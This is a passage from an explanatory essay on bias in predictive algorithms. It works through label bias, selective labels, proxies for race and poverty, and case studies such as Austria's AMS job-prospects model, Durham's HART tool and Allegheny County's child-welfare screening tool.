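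Other companies began to run the same check. Milliman, which sells competing software, tested two of its models for Medicare patients and reported no racial bias by the 2019 definition. Milliman was assessing its own products, but it used a comparison the industry had not routinely made before.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original researchers repeated their finding with other health organisations, and that badly chosen labels caused bias far more often than unrepresentative data did. Clinics, for example, try to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but train their models on all missed appointments, including those of people who couldn't get there. Systems that grade arthritis from knee X-rays learn from radiologists, who miss some causes of pain that affect poorly served groups.

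The original numbers are for one product a decade ago and don't describe today's tools, but the general problem remains. In June 2026, the health policy organisation KFF interviewed Obermeyer about the industry's progress in an episode titled *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

### Outcomes that exist for only some people

A lender can observe repayment only by people it lends to. An employer can observe the work only of people it hires, and a court can observe whether defendants offend after release only if it releases them. Researchers call these recorded outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines who has one.

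Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 10% of each would default. It lends to everyone in the first group. Its loan officers distrust the second group and accept only the 400 applicants who impress them most at interview, of whom 4% default. Of the 600 they reject, 14% would have defaulted. The recorded default rates are therefore 10% and 4%, so a model trained on these records without the interview notes will rate the second group as much safer. The officers' past discrimination has biased the model in favour of the group they distrusted, and the lender will lose money by relying on its predictions.

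If the officers had turned the 600 away at random, the recorded rate would have been about 10% and the only effect would have been a smaller sample. Missing outcomes therefore distort a model when the earlier decision-makers used information that predicts the outcome but isn't in the data. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, points out that evaluations of criminal risk scores lack some outcomes because they leave out defendants who stayed in detention, although courts use the scores for all defendants.

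Developers can make labels less accurate by treating a missing outcome as a negative one. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a health organisation that wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetic patients with high blood sugar. The usual approach counts patients without a test result as having low blood sugar. If 20% of each of two groups have high blood sugar, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other regardless of their condition, the recorded rates will be 16% and 8%, the same kind of undercount that undetected offences produce.

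The organisation instead trained its model only on people who had taken the test, applied it to everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest predicted risk. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods. This approach still assumes that untested people have similar blood sugar to tested people with similar records. The kits can be used to check that assumption among people with high scores, but finding those whom the model wrongly scored as low risk would require sending some kits at random.

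### Labels that record past judgments

Often no later event shows whether a decision was right, so developers train models on the decisions themselves. St George's Medical School in London did this with its past admissions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and ethnic minorities. Coston puts British benefit fraud in the same category, and describes DWP's label as any inaccuracy in a claim, deliberate or not. The advances model used a narrower label, an investigator's finding of fraud, but this was still a judgment.

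Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how an unfair preference passes from labels into a model. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20 points, and treated these scores as correct. They then raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount. They trained models on the altered scores and the text of the applications, which other software had turned into lists of numbers. Gender was not one of the inputs.

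The researchers then compared how a model scored male and female versions of the same application. For their experiment, the average gap follows a formula:

gap = gap with honest scores + 2b × g

g measures how strongly the text reveals the applicant's gender. If the text contained no clue, g would be 0 and the false scores would not affect the gap. In this case g was 0.91, so adding one point for men and taking one from women widened the gap by about 1.8 points. When b reached 2.5, almost no women remained among the top fifth of applicants. The quality of the admitted class, measured by the honest scores, also fell because weaker men displaced stronger women.

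A model can produce unfair outputs even when its labels are fair. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down applications containing terms such as "women's", is usually cited as a model that learned from prejudiced hiring. Isley and colleagues suggest that it might instead have used gendered words to stand in for missing information about a job-relevant trait that was more common in one gender. They saw a similar effect in their own experiment, where a model trained on the staff's honest scores rated male versions about 0.6 points lower, although those scores showed no significant gender difference after accounting for qualifications.

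### Testing a label

To test a label, investigators need a measurement that doesn't come from it. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend starting with the decision and stating what the decision-maker would ideally know. The investigator then divides people into bands by score and compares the groups within each band on the best available measure of that information. If groups in the same band have similar spending but different levels of illness, the bias comes from the label.

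Finding that measure can take work. In one emergency department, staff sorted patients using a nurse's judgment of urgency and a prediction of how many resources each patient would need. The researchers asked doctors and nurses to list the critical conditions they would least want to miss, then looked for these in the medical records. The existing method caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in black patients. Several imperfect measures are better than one, because even a count of chronic conditions depends on a patient having seen a doctor. If black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the difference in illness.

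A statistical measure may help detect problems with a label before it is chosen. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) proposes one called AEquity, which compares how readily an algorithm learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity differed between black and white patients when risk was defined by predicted spending, but not when it was defined by predicted chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, racial differences remained even with the chronic-conditions label.

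Coston proposes a formal test for a different failure, in which a model predicts something it shouldn't. The test is based on discriminant validity, an idea from psychology. A depression questionnaire lacks discriminant validity if its answers predict anxiety just as well as depression. To test an algorithm, the investigator picks one or more acceptable labels, such as grades and exam results, and one outcome that the score shouldn't predict, such as race. The investigator adjusts the score separately to give the best probability of each outcome, then calculates the error in each probability for each person. The algorithm passes if it predicts the acceptable labels better than the unacceptable one, by more than chance would explain.

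Coston applied this test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admissions test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the outcome it predicted best for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race also failed.

The failure is less informative than it looks. In these data, 93% of the students were white and about half had above-median grades. After adjustment, an uninformative score would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For every white student, the first probability is closer to the truth than the second, so even this score would seem to predict race better than grades. The separate adjustments don't remove this effect of different base rates, though they are supposed to.

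Another of Coston's figures is better evidence because base rates don't affect it. If a white and a non-white student are picked at random, the model gives the white student the higher score 89% of the time. If one student with above-median first-year grades and one with below-median grades are picked instead, the model scores the student with the better grades higher only 63% of the time. The model separates students by race better than by the result it was built to predict. This is a good reason to re-examine the task, though it doesn't show why the score and race are so closely related.

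Passing the test wouldn't show that a label is valid either. As Coston acknowledges, a criminal risk score might predict rearrest better than it predicts race even if rearrest is a poor record of offending. A test for race can also miss serious errors. The hospital algorithm put black patients at the 52nd percentile on average and white patients at the 50th, so its scores barely distinguished the groups, but they were seriously wrong about who was ill.

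### When better measurement is enough

In the invented town, a thorough check of 1,000 randomly chosen people from each group would find about 100 offenders in each. The agency would then know that the true rates are equal and that inspectors had been detecting 30% of offences in one group and 15% in the other. It could train a model on the checked cases, or correct the old records by dividing each group's recorded rate by its detection rate. The correction is cheaper but gives accurate individual scores only if detection doesn't vary much within each group.

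This works because a patient's blood sugar is high or low whether or not anyone tests it. An applicant's merit is harder to establish, because people disagree about what it consists of. To address this, Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that ought to count, such as coursework and work experience, and used a language model to grade every application on each. Models that used only these grades showed almost no gap between male and female versions of applications, and chose better and more balanced classes even after training on the falsified scores. When the researchers added the full text back in, the models predicted the falsified scores more accurately and the unfalsified scores less accurately.

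The list protects against a preference for men as such, but not against overvaluing something that men do more often. When the researchers falsified the scores to favour economics, business and engineering graduates, the list included those degrees, so the model learned to reward them and the quality of the class fell. To remove that error, someone has to decide how much an economics degree should count, which measurement cannot settle.

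Better measurement also leaves real differences between groups in place. In the hospital study, black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients had 1.2. A model that predicts illness correctly will reproduce this inequality, and more of the help will go to the sicker group because a high score brings extra care. A bank that used equally accurate records of unequal incomes to screen people for loans would reject a larger share of applicants from the poorer group.

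## Accurate predictions about an unequal society

If the bank's income records are accurate and its model predicts missed payments equally well for both groups, an audit will not find a data error that explains why the poorer group gets fewer loans. Any injustice lies in how the incomes came to differ or in how the bank uses its predictions.

### Injustice without a culprit

The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known account of how a society can disadvantage people without anyone intending it. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) quotes her definition of structural injustice from *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). An injustice is structural if the way a society works leaves whole groups constantly at risk of being dominated, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities.

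Young's main example is Sandy, a single mother whose landlord sells her building to a developer. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. Landlords then want three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she faces homelessness. The seller, the developer and the landlords all follow ordinary rules, and none of them wishes her harm. Young distinguishes Sandy's situation from a wrong done by an identifiable person and from deliberate oppression by a state.

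Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, apply the idea to lending with a simple model. The lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above a single cut-off, and refused applicants stay as they were. A borrower who pays on time becomes more financially secure, and one who pays late becomes less so. If p is a borrower's chance of paying on time, it changes on average by

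kp − ck(1 − p)

where k is the gain from paying on time and c is how many times larger the penalty for lateness is.

If k is 5 percentage points and c is 2, a borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 points on average, while one with a 70% chance gains 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. If these borrowers are typical of two groups, one round of lending widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 23. With a stricter cut-off of 80%, the lender refuses the second borrower and the gap becomes 23.5. Zhang and Hosoi prove that lending cannot narrow the average gap if the advantaged group is ahead at every point on the scale above the cut-off, even though the lender in this model has no prejudice and judges every borrower's chance of repaying correctly.

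### Redlining

A real difference between groups or places doesn't prove that an earlier injustice caused it. As Loi and colleagues point out, crime also clusters in entertainment districts, where people drink, carry cash and stay out late. Showing that injustice caused a difference takes historical and causal evidence, and some of the best comes from research on American housing.

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that refinanced mortgages, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities from A to D by how risky it considered lending there. Its appraisers counted black residents as a risk. The agency coloured the D areas red on its maps, and the practice of refusing credit to such areas became known as redlining.

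Many redlined areas were already poor, so comparing them with better-graded areas would exaggerate the effect of the maps. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) instead compared places close to either side of the agency's lines, then checked whether the differences also appeared across similar boundaries where the agency had drawn no line. They also compared cities just above and just below the population size at which the agency made maps. They concluded that the maps reduced home ownership, house values and rents in the lower-graded areas and increased segregation for decades.

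In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback and colleagues dispute the importance of the maps. They found that another agency, the Federal Housing Administration, was already refusing to insure mortgages in the neighbourhoods where most black city-dwellers lived, and that the agency that made the maps lent widely to black homeowners. These findings seriously challenge the estimated effect of the maps, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that federal policy kept credit from black neighbourhoods.

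The evidence for effects beyond housing is less direct. Loi and colleagues cite studies that link redlined areas to worse health and a greater risk of suffering violence in adulthood. Some adjust for individual characteristics, but other differences between the areas could still explain part of the link.

For many American families a house is the main store of wealth, so a family that couldn't get a mortgage in 1950 had less to pass on. A grandchild who applies for a loan today might earn the same salary as another applicant but have $5,000 in savings when the other has $40,000. The grandchild would then be more likely to miss payments after losing a job, so a model that rates the grandchild as the greater risk is correct. Today's lender may know nothing about the deliberate policy under which agencies refused the mortgages.

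### Judging people partly by their group

In the early 1970s two economists, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, explained how discrimination could persist among employers who had no prejudice and only wanted to make money. Phelps's employer cannot see an applicant's ability, only an imperfect sign of it, such as a test score. In the simplest version, the best guess mixes the score with the average for the applicant's group:

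best guess = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose r is 0.6 and two applicants both score 70, but the average is 60 in the first applicant's group and 50 in the second's. The employer's best guesses are 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66 for the first applicant and 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 for the second. Each guess is right on average for people with that score from that group, but the second is 4 points lower because of how other people did. With a perfect test the difference would disappear, so better information about individuals reduces this kind of discrimination.

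Economists call this statistical discrimination, a term that is easy to confuse with statistical bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) uses the idea to explain racial disparities in COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending, but attributes them to the use of rearrest as the label. That is a different problem, because Phelps's employer would treat the two applicants differently even if every record were correct.

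Arrow showed that employers can create a skill gap between groups by expecting one. If employers think that few members of a group have trained for skilled work, they will hesitate to offer its members skilled jobs. Training then pays less for that group, so fewer of its members train, and the employers turn out to be right. Two equally talented groups can end up with different skills this way, and a model fitted to the results would be accurate.

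The law professor Sandra Mayson argued more generally in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the root of racial inequality in criminal risk assessment is prediction itself, rather than any particular dataset or algorithm. All prediction extends patterns from the past. If black people were arrested more often than others in the past, any method that predicts arrests from that past will predict more arrests for them in future. The same is true of a judge who relies on experience, so the problem would remain without the algorithm.

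The argument holds when a model predicts individual outcomes accurately and the outcome is more common in one group. But people still choose which outcome to predict, and the hospital programme identified very different patients when researchers had it predict illness instead of spending. Predicting that an inequality will continue also does not by itself make it continue, and Mayson wanted courts to consider supporting high-risk defendants rather than only detaining them.

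### One set of records, several explanations

In the invented town, the recorded offence rates were 3% in group A and 1.5% in group B because inspectors detected offences in group A twice as often. But the same records could have come from a town with fair inspectors and a real difference in behaviour, or from several other towns:

| Explanation | Group A: true rate × detection | Group B: true rate × detection |
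|---|---|---|
| Equal behaviour, unequal detection | 10% × 30% = 3% | 10% × 15% = 1.5% |
| Unequal behaviour, equal detection | 10% × 30% = 3% | 5% × 30% = 1.5% |
| Some of each | 10% × 30% = 3% | 7.5% × 20% = 1.5% |
| Detection harsher on group B | 10% × 30% = 3% | 3% × 50% = 1.5% |

The developers need to know which row is true, but they can't find out by collecting more records from the same inspectors or building a more elaborate model. A corrected model should give the groups the same average score if their behaviour is equal, but the same correction would introduce an error if detection is equal.

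The computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016) that people who design fair algorithms usually make an assumption about how well the data reflect people. Some assume that "what you see is what you get", meaning that the data show people roughly as they are, so they trust a model that fits the records. Others assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups are in fact alike and any recorded difference is a distortion, so they adjust the model's outputs until the groups match.

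In their work, the equality assumption can also be read as a moral principle rather than a claim about measurement. On this reading, the groups may really differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of local schools, so the decision should treat them as alike. People on both sides of these arguments tend to confuse the two readings. Proof that the groups differ would refute the factual claim but not the moral principle.

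### The dispute over crime rates

These assumptions cause the most argument over American crime statistics. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. They add that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who offends. Loi and colleagues also criticise predictive policing, but cite an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in black neighbourhoods as in white ones. They attribute the difference to segregation, redlining and disinvestment.

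Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument is strongest for drug offences. They cite survey estimates that black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. Black and white people are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest black people for possession at about twice the rate. Some people will lie in surveys about drug use, but lying would have to differ greatly by race to explain gaps this large.

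Their case about violence is weaker. They cite research that found no support for a higher rate of violent offending among black people after controlling for socioeconomic conditions, neighbourhood crime rates, policing and other factors. This is good evidence against the claim that race itself explains violence, but it doesn't contradict the fivefold difference, which was calculated without these controls. If segregation concentrated poverty and poverty raised crime, controlling for poverty and neighbourhood crime removes the difference that the injustice produced.

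The COMPAS data pose the same difficulty. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found a gap of between 12% and 19% in recorded reoffending between black and white defendants who were otherwise similar. They think biased arrests probably explain it, partly because another study found a racial gap of about 11% in pretrial detention. But courts decide who is detained, so the detention gap is weak evidence of how often police detect offences. The comparison also accounts only for characteristics in the dataset, so the reoffending gap could partly reflect unrecorded living conditions.

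Victim surveys provide evidence that doesn't come from the police. In the US National Crime Victimization Survey, a large sample of people report crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported to the police, and victims of violence describe the offender. The Bureau of Justice Statistics compared these descriptions with arrests in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*. Black people were about 13% of the population and 36% of those arrested for serious non-fatal violence, and their share of arrests was not significantly different from their share of the offenders victims described. Biased arrests therefore can't explain most of the national gap between Black people's share of the population and their share of arrests for these crimes. The comparison is fairly rough, since victims can misjudge an offender's race and a national average could hide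 biased policing in particular cities.

Homicide figures are useful because a death is hard to overlook, so the count depends much less on where police patrol than counts of most other crimes do. Black Americans die by homicide at several times the rate of white Americans. The figures for offenders are less certain because many killings go unsolved.

Neither source covers drug possession, because it has no victim to interview or count. A score that predicts rearrest for any offence therefore mixes crimes where unequal detection explains much of the difference in arrest rates with crimes where it explains much less. The sources also don't show why rates of violence differ between groups, or that any particular person is dangerous, since most people in every group commit no violent crime.

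### Austria's job-prospects model

In Austria, employment is easier to record than crime because the social insurance system registers most people's jobs. In 2018 the country's public employment service, the AMS, announced a model that would estimate each unemployed person's chance of finding work and help advisers decide what support to offer. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter published the method, including one full equation, in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018).

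The model is a logistic regression. Its inputs are sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties, type of occupation, local job market and several facts about work history. People go into the high group if the model predicts more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. They go into the low group if it predicts less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days within two years. Everyone else goes into the middle group.

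In the published equation, for the seven-month prediction, the starting point is an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, a steady record of service work and a favourable local job market. His total is 0.10, which converts to a chance of 52%. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, care duties 0.15, being 50 or over 0.70 and a health impairment 0.67:

| Person, otherwise like the starting case | Total | Predicted chance |
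|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman under 30 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman under 30 with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| Woman aged 50 or over | −0.74 | 32% |
| Woman aged 50 or over with a health impairment | −1.41 | 20% |

The deduction for women caused an outcry. According to an official defence of the model, published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, work history had the strongest influence. The equation confirms this, since it subtracts 0.74 for having worked less than three-quarters of the previous four years. But a career break to look after children shortens a work history, so some of the difference between men and women may also enter the model through work history.

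By its own measure, the model was about equally accurate for both sexes. Holl and colleagues report these results for people with complete records at the start of unemployment (the middle shares follow by subtraction):

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share in high group | 39% | 21% |
| Share in middle group | 58% | 74% |
| Share in low group | 3% | 5% |
| Correct predictions, high group | 80% | 80% |
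| Correct predictions, low group | 85% | 84% |

These figures leave out the middle group, which contains most people and probably the hardest cases to predict. They also leave out people with incomplete Austrian records, such as recent migrants and young people. The developers built separate models for them. In one set of 8,000 such cases in Vienna, 29% were in the low group and none in the high group.

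*Bias does not equal bias* (2021), a paper in Internet Policy Review, argues that the deduction for women was a correct, if simplified, description of a labour market that disadvantages them. It calls this "societal bias" and distinguishes it from errors in the data. Developers can try to correct errors, but "repairing" an accurate description would only make the model less accurate. The paper recommends changing how the AMS uses the model, which could be used to reveal inequality and direct help to the people with the lowest chances.

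This is largely right, but the paper goes too far when it attributes the deduction to the combined prejudice of recruiters and employers. The regression compares men and women who match on broad categories, with only two types of occupation and three levels of education. The remaining gap could come from employers who prefer men, differences in the hours people can work, or differences in training that the categories miss. The model was also incomplete because it counted care duties only for women. A father who looked after his children got no deduction, whatever employers thought of him. The model learned from cases in 2015 and 2016, and the pandemic changed the job market before the planned national launch in January 2021.

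A lower score could mean more help, because the AMS planned to concentrate expensive training and job subsidies on the middle group. Women were more likely than men to be in this group. The AMS expected the high group to manage largely alone and planned to send many people in the low group to cheaper outside counselling. People with several disadvantages and people who had been out of work for a long time were most at risk of losing support. Among cases with complete records, 4% were in the low group at the start of unemployment and 45% were after a year.

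The plan assumed that expensive support achieved too little for people in the low group. In *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption for the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation. They rebuilt the model for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, then compared those who had received support with similar people who had not. Wage subsidies and temporary jobs in social enterprises helped the low group more than the middle group. Training by outside providers raised employment by more percentage points in the middle group, but by a larger proportion in the low group.

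An invented example shows how the AMS could have gone wrong even with accurate predictions. Suppose a subsidy raises the share of people in work from 50% to 58% in the middle group and from 10% to 25% in the low group. The middle group still has far more people in work, but the subsidy produced a gain nearly twice as large, in percentage points, in the low group. The model predicted who would find work, but the AMS needed to know whose chances the support would improve. According to Eppel and colleagues, most other countries with such models use them to find people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

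Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, citing the lack of a legal basis and unlawful profiling. The AMS won an appeal that December, but a higher court overturned that ruling in 2023. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025 because advisers still made the final decision. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the court pointed to the advisers' training, their interviews with jobseekers and their authority to correct the model's results.

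By the time the AMS won in court, it had deleted the data and nearly all of the development work, worth about €2.5 million, and its head said it would not revive the system, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The case concerned data protection and the role of human advisers, so it did not settle whether an employment service may give women lower scores because the labour market treats them worse.

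## Proxies for race and poverty

Austria's model had an input for sex, so anyone who read the equation could see how much being a woman lowered a person's score. Many agencies leave protected attributes out of their models, but the remaining inputs can carry much of the same information. An input proxy is a variable that stands in for something the developers have not given the model. A postcode can stand in for race, and a gap in employment can stand in for having had children.

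Nearly every useful input correlates with some protected group, so a correlation alone doesn't make an input suspect. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count the use of an input as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the institution comes at least partly from that correlation.

A hypothetical lender has equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. In both groups, 5% of people with savings and 25% of people without savings miss payments. Three-quarters of group A have savings, compared with a quarter of group B, so 10% of A and 20% of B miss payments. Group A makes up 80% of applicants from the north side of town, and group B makes up 80% from the south side. Where people live has no effect of its own on repayment.

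| Share who miss payments | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| North side | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| South side | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| With savings | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Without savings | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Address and savings both predict missed payments among all applicants. But within each group, applicants from either side of town miss payments at the same rate, so address is predictive only because it indicates which group an applicant probably belongs to. Savings make the same difference in both groups, and once a lender knows an applicant's savings, knowing the address or group doesn't improve the prediction.

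An analyst can look for this pattern in real data by temporarily adding group membership to the model. If the weight on postcode falls to zero, postcode was only a proxy for the group. Often the weight will shrink but not reach zero, because postcode may be linked both to race and to another relevant factor, such as local flood risk in home insurance. The test requires data on each person's group, which many agencies lack. DWP had this problem when too few claimants answered its optional questions.

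A variable can pass the test and still pass on the effects of an injustice. Group B might have less savings because lenders refused mortgages to its members' grandparents. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives the example of lenders who require a certain job or income. This rule looks neutral, but it can count as discriminatory where some groups have much more trouble getting well-paid work.

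### Deleting the protected attribute

Suppose an agency's records show fraud in 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The groups are the same size, and the rates differ only because investigators detected fraud in B twice as often. A model with an input for group would score everyone in A at 10% and everyone in B at 20%. The agency deletes that input. But 90% of B and only 10% of A live on the south side, and the percentages are the same for having a low income and for having gaps in work history. Within each group, the three traits are unrelated to one another.

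If the model has only the postcode, 90% of the people it scores on the south side come from B. It fits the records best by giving them 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%, and by giving people on the north side 11%. The average score in B is then 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 11% = 18.2%. Each further trait brings the averages closer to what they were before the deletion:

| Inputs | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Gap in points |
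|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 |
| Postcode | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.4 |
| Postcode and income | 11.1% | 18.9% | 7.8 |
| Postcode, income and work history | 10.5% | 19.5% | 9.0 |

These traits reveal the group more clearly than most single variables would, but a real model may use hundreds of weaker proxies. The deletion also shifts some of the burden onto members of group A. About 3% of them have exactly two of the three traits, and the model now scores them at 19% because it cannot distinguish them from members of B in similar circumstances.

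Deleting an attribute works only to the extent that the other inputs don't reveal it. Isley and colleagues, for example, found that the text of applications revealed applicants' gender.

### What institutions record about poor people

Poverty affects which records exist. Parents with money can see a private therapist, pay for a private drug clinic or borrow from relatives in a bad month, while poor parents are more likely to get the same help from a public agency, which keeps a record. Suppose 30% of rich parents and 30% of poor parents have been treated for a mental health problem, and a county's database includes 90% of the poor parents who were treated but 10% of the rich ones. The database will then show treatment for 27% of poor parents and 3% of rich ones. If the county's model counts recorded treatment as a sign of risk, poor families will get higher scores for something equally common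 in both groups.

Someone who has never had a mortgage or a credit card has a thin credit file, which gives lenders little evidence of whether they would repay. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that American credit scores were roughly 5 to 10% less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers than for others. The main cause was sparse data in the files rather than a badly fitted model, so a more complex algorithm using the same files would not help much.

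The formula for Phelps's employer also shows how a noisy score harms borrowers who are likely to repay. Suppose 80% of all applicants repay, and two applicants each have a true chance of 95%. One has a full file, which gives the score a reliability of 0.8, so the lender's best guess will typically be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. The other has a thin file, which lowers the reliability to 0.4 and the best guess to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%. A lender with a cut-off of 88% will accept the first and refuse the second. The lender can't pick out the good risks among people with thin files, but it doesn't systematically underestimate the group, since its guesses for the poor risks are too high.

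Noise can raise a group's approval rate if the cut-off is below average, because it pulls weak applicants' scores towards the middle. But in the mortgage market that Blattner and Nelson modelled, noise did harm overall. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the disparity in approval rates.

The law gives people little protection against discrimination for being poor. Poverty is not one of the nine characteristics protected by Britain's Equality Act. The Act does require certain public bodies in Scotland (since 2018) and Wales (since 2021) to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce inequalities linked to socio-economic disadvantage, but an individual can't sue over a breach. In the United States, the Supreme Court declined in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973) to give poverty the strict constitutional protection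 that race has. There are narrow exceptions, such as the federal rule that lenders may not discriminate against people because their income comes from public assistance. Otherwise, a person who objects to a score that penalises poverty usually has to show that it disadvantages a protected group more than others, and the institution can then try to justify it.

### Postcodes in Durham

Police in Durham, in north-east England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to forecast whether someone they had arrested would commit a serious offence, a lesser one or none in the next two years. Officers consulted it when deciding who could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered people at moderate risk an alternative to prosecution. According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), the developers trained HART on about 104,000 custody records from 2008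 to 2012. Of its 34 inputs, 29 concerned the person's history of offending.

Two other inputs came from the person's address. They were the first part of the postcode and a code from Mosaic, a commercial system from the credit company Experian that sorts households into social types. In 2018, Big Brother Watch drew attention to the purchase of the Mosaic data and objected to types with names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth".

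Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that the address variables could act as measures of deprivation. They argued that no single input determined a person's forecast, because HART combined 509 decision trees, each a branching series of questions. This means that police would not label someone high-risk for an address alone, but two people with the same criminal record could still get different forecasts because of where they lived. If address never changed a forecast, there would have been no purpose in including it.

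The force planned to drop one of the two address variables when it updated the model. Narayanan counts Durham's changes among the few cases of an institution changing its system in response to such complaints. But removing one variable achieves little if the other identifies the same neighbourhoods. Durham has since stopped using HART.

### Public records and child welfare in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse or severe neglect, so the tool covers only the reports that staff are allowed to dismiss. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 possible inputs (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

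The model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and software converts this to a score from 1 to 20. If a household scores 18 or more and has a child under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk" label and the default is to investigate. If it scores 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors regularly override both defaults, and the investigators never see the score.

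The model is therefore trained to predict a court's decision to remove a child, although the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". A family's contact with public agencies can make removal more likely without putting the child in more danger, for instance because more officials are watching the family.

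The best-known criticism of Allegheny County's tool is in *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. She argues that the tool draws on data about families who use public services and has nothing comparable for those who pay privately, so poor and working-class families get higher scores and more scrutiny. In a later reply to the county, Eubanks (2018) quoted the official in charge of its data analysis as saying "We definitely oversample the poor" and adding that the data could still help protect children. On an older version of its web page, the county's Department of Human Services said that Eubanks's account contained "numerous inaccuracies".

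The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, later obtained the county's data and the model's weights. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* examines "ever-in" variables, which a family cannot change because they record whether anyone in the household has ever appeared in a particular public database.

| Someone in the household has ever: | Black households | Other households |
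|---|---|---|
| been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

The benefits variables flag almost every black household and most other households, because so many reported families are poor. These variables are a closer proxy for poverty than for race. The jail and probation variables differ more between racial groups.

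The ACLU's researchers then retrained the model without the "ever-in" variables. They measured its performance by the probability that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home would score higher than one who stayed. Random scoring would give 0.5. Without the variables, the probability fell from 0.739 to 0.737. The county could therefore have left them out with almost no loss of accuracy, which makes it hard to justify counting a parent's old jail record against a family.

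But removing the "ever-in" variables did little to reduce racial inequality either. In reports involving five or more people, the original model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without those variables, the gap was 15.6 points.

Some of the disparity came from the choice to show screeners one result per household. The model scores each child, but the household's result depends on the highest score. In the ACLU's example, someone reports a concern about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the whole household is labeled high-risk because a 15-year-old in the family scores 18. Under this policy, 33% of black households and 20% of others would have been labeled high-risk. Black households scored higher than others with the same number of children, so family size doesn't explain the difference.

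The county defends the tool by comparing it with its staff's earlier decisions. Staff had dismissed 27% of the highest-risk reports and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, though the model itself determined which reports counted as high or low risk. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with the ethicists it had consulted that, given the tool's greater accuracy, there would be "significant ethical issues in not using" it.

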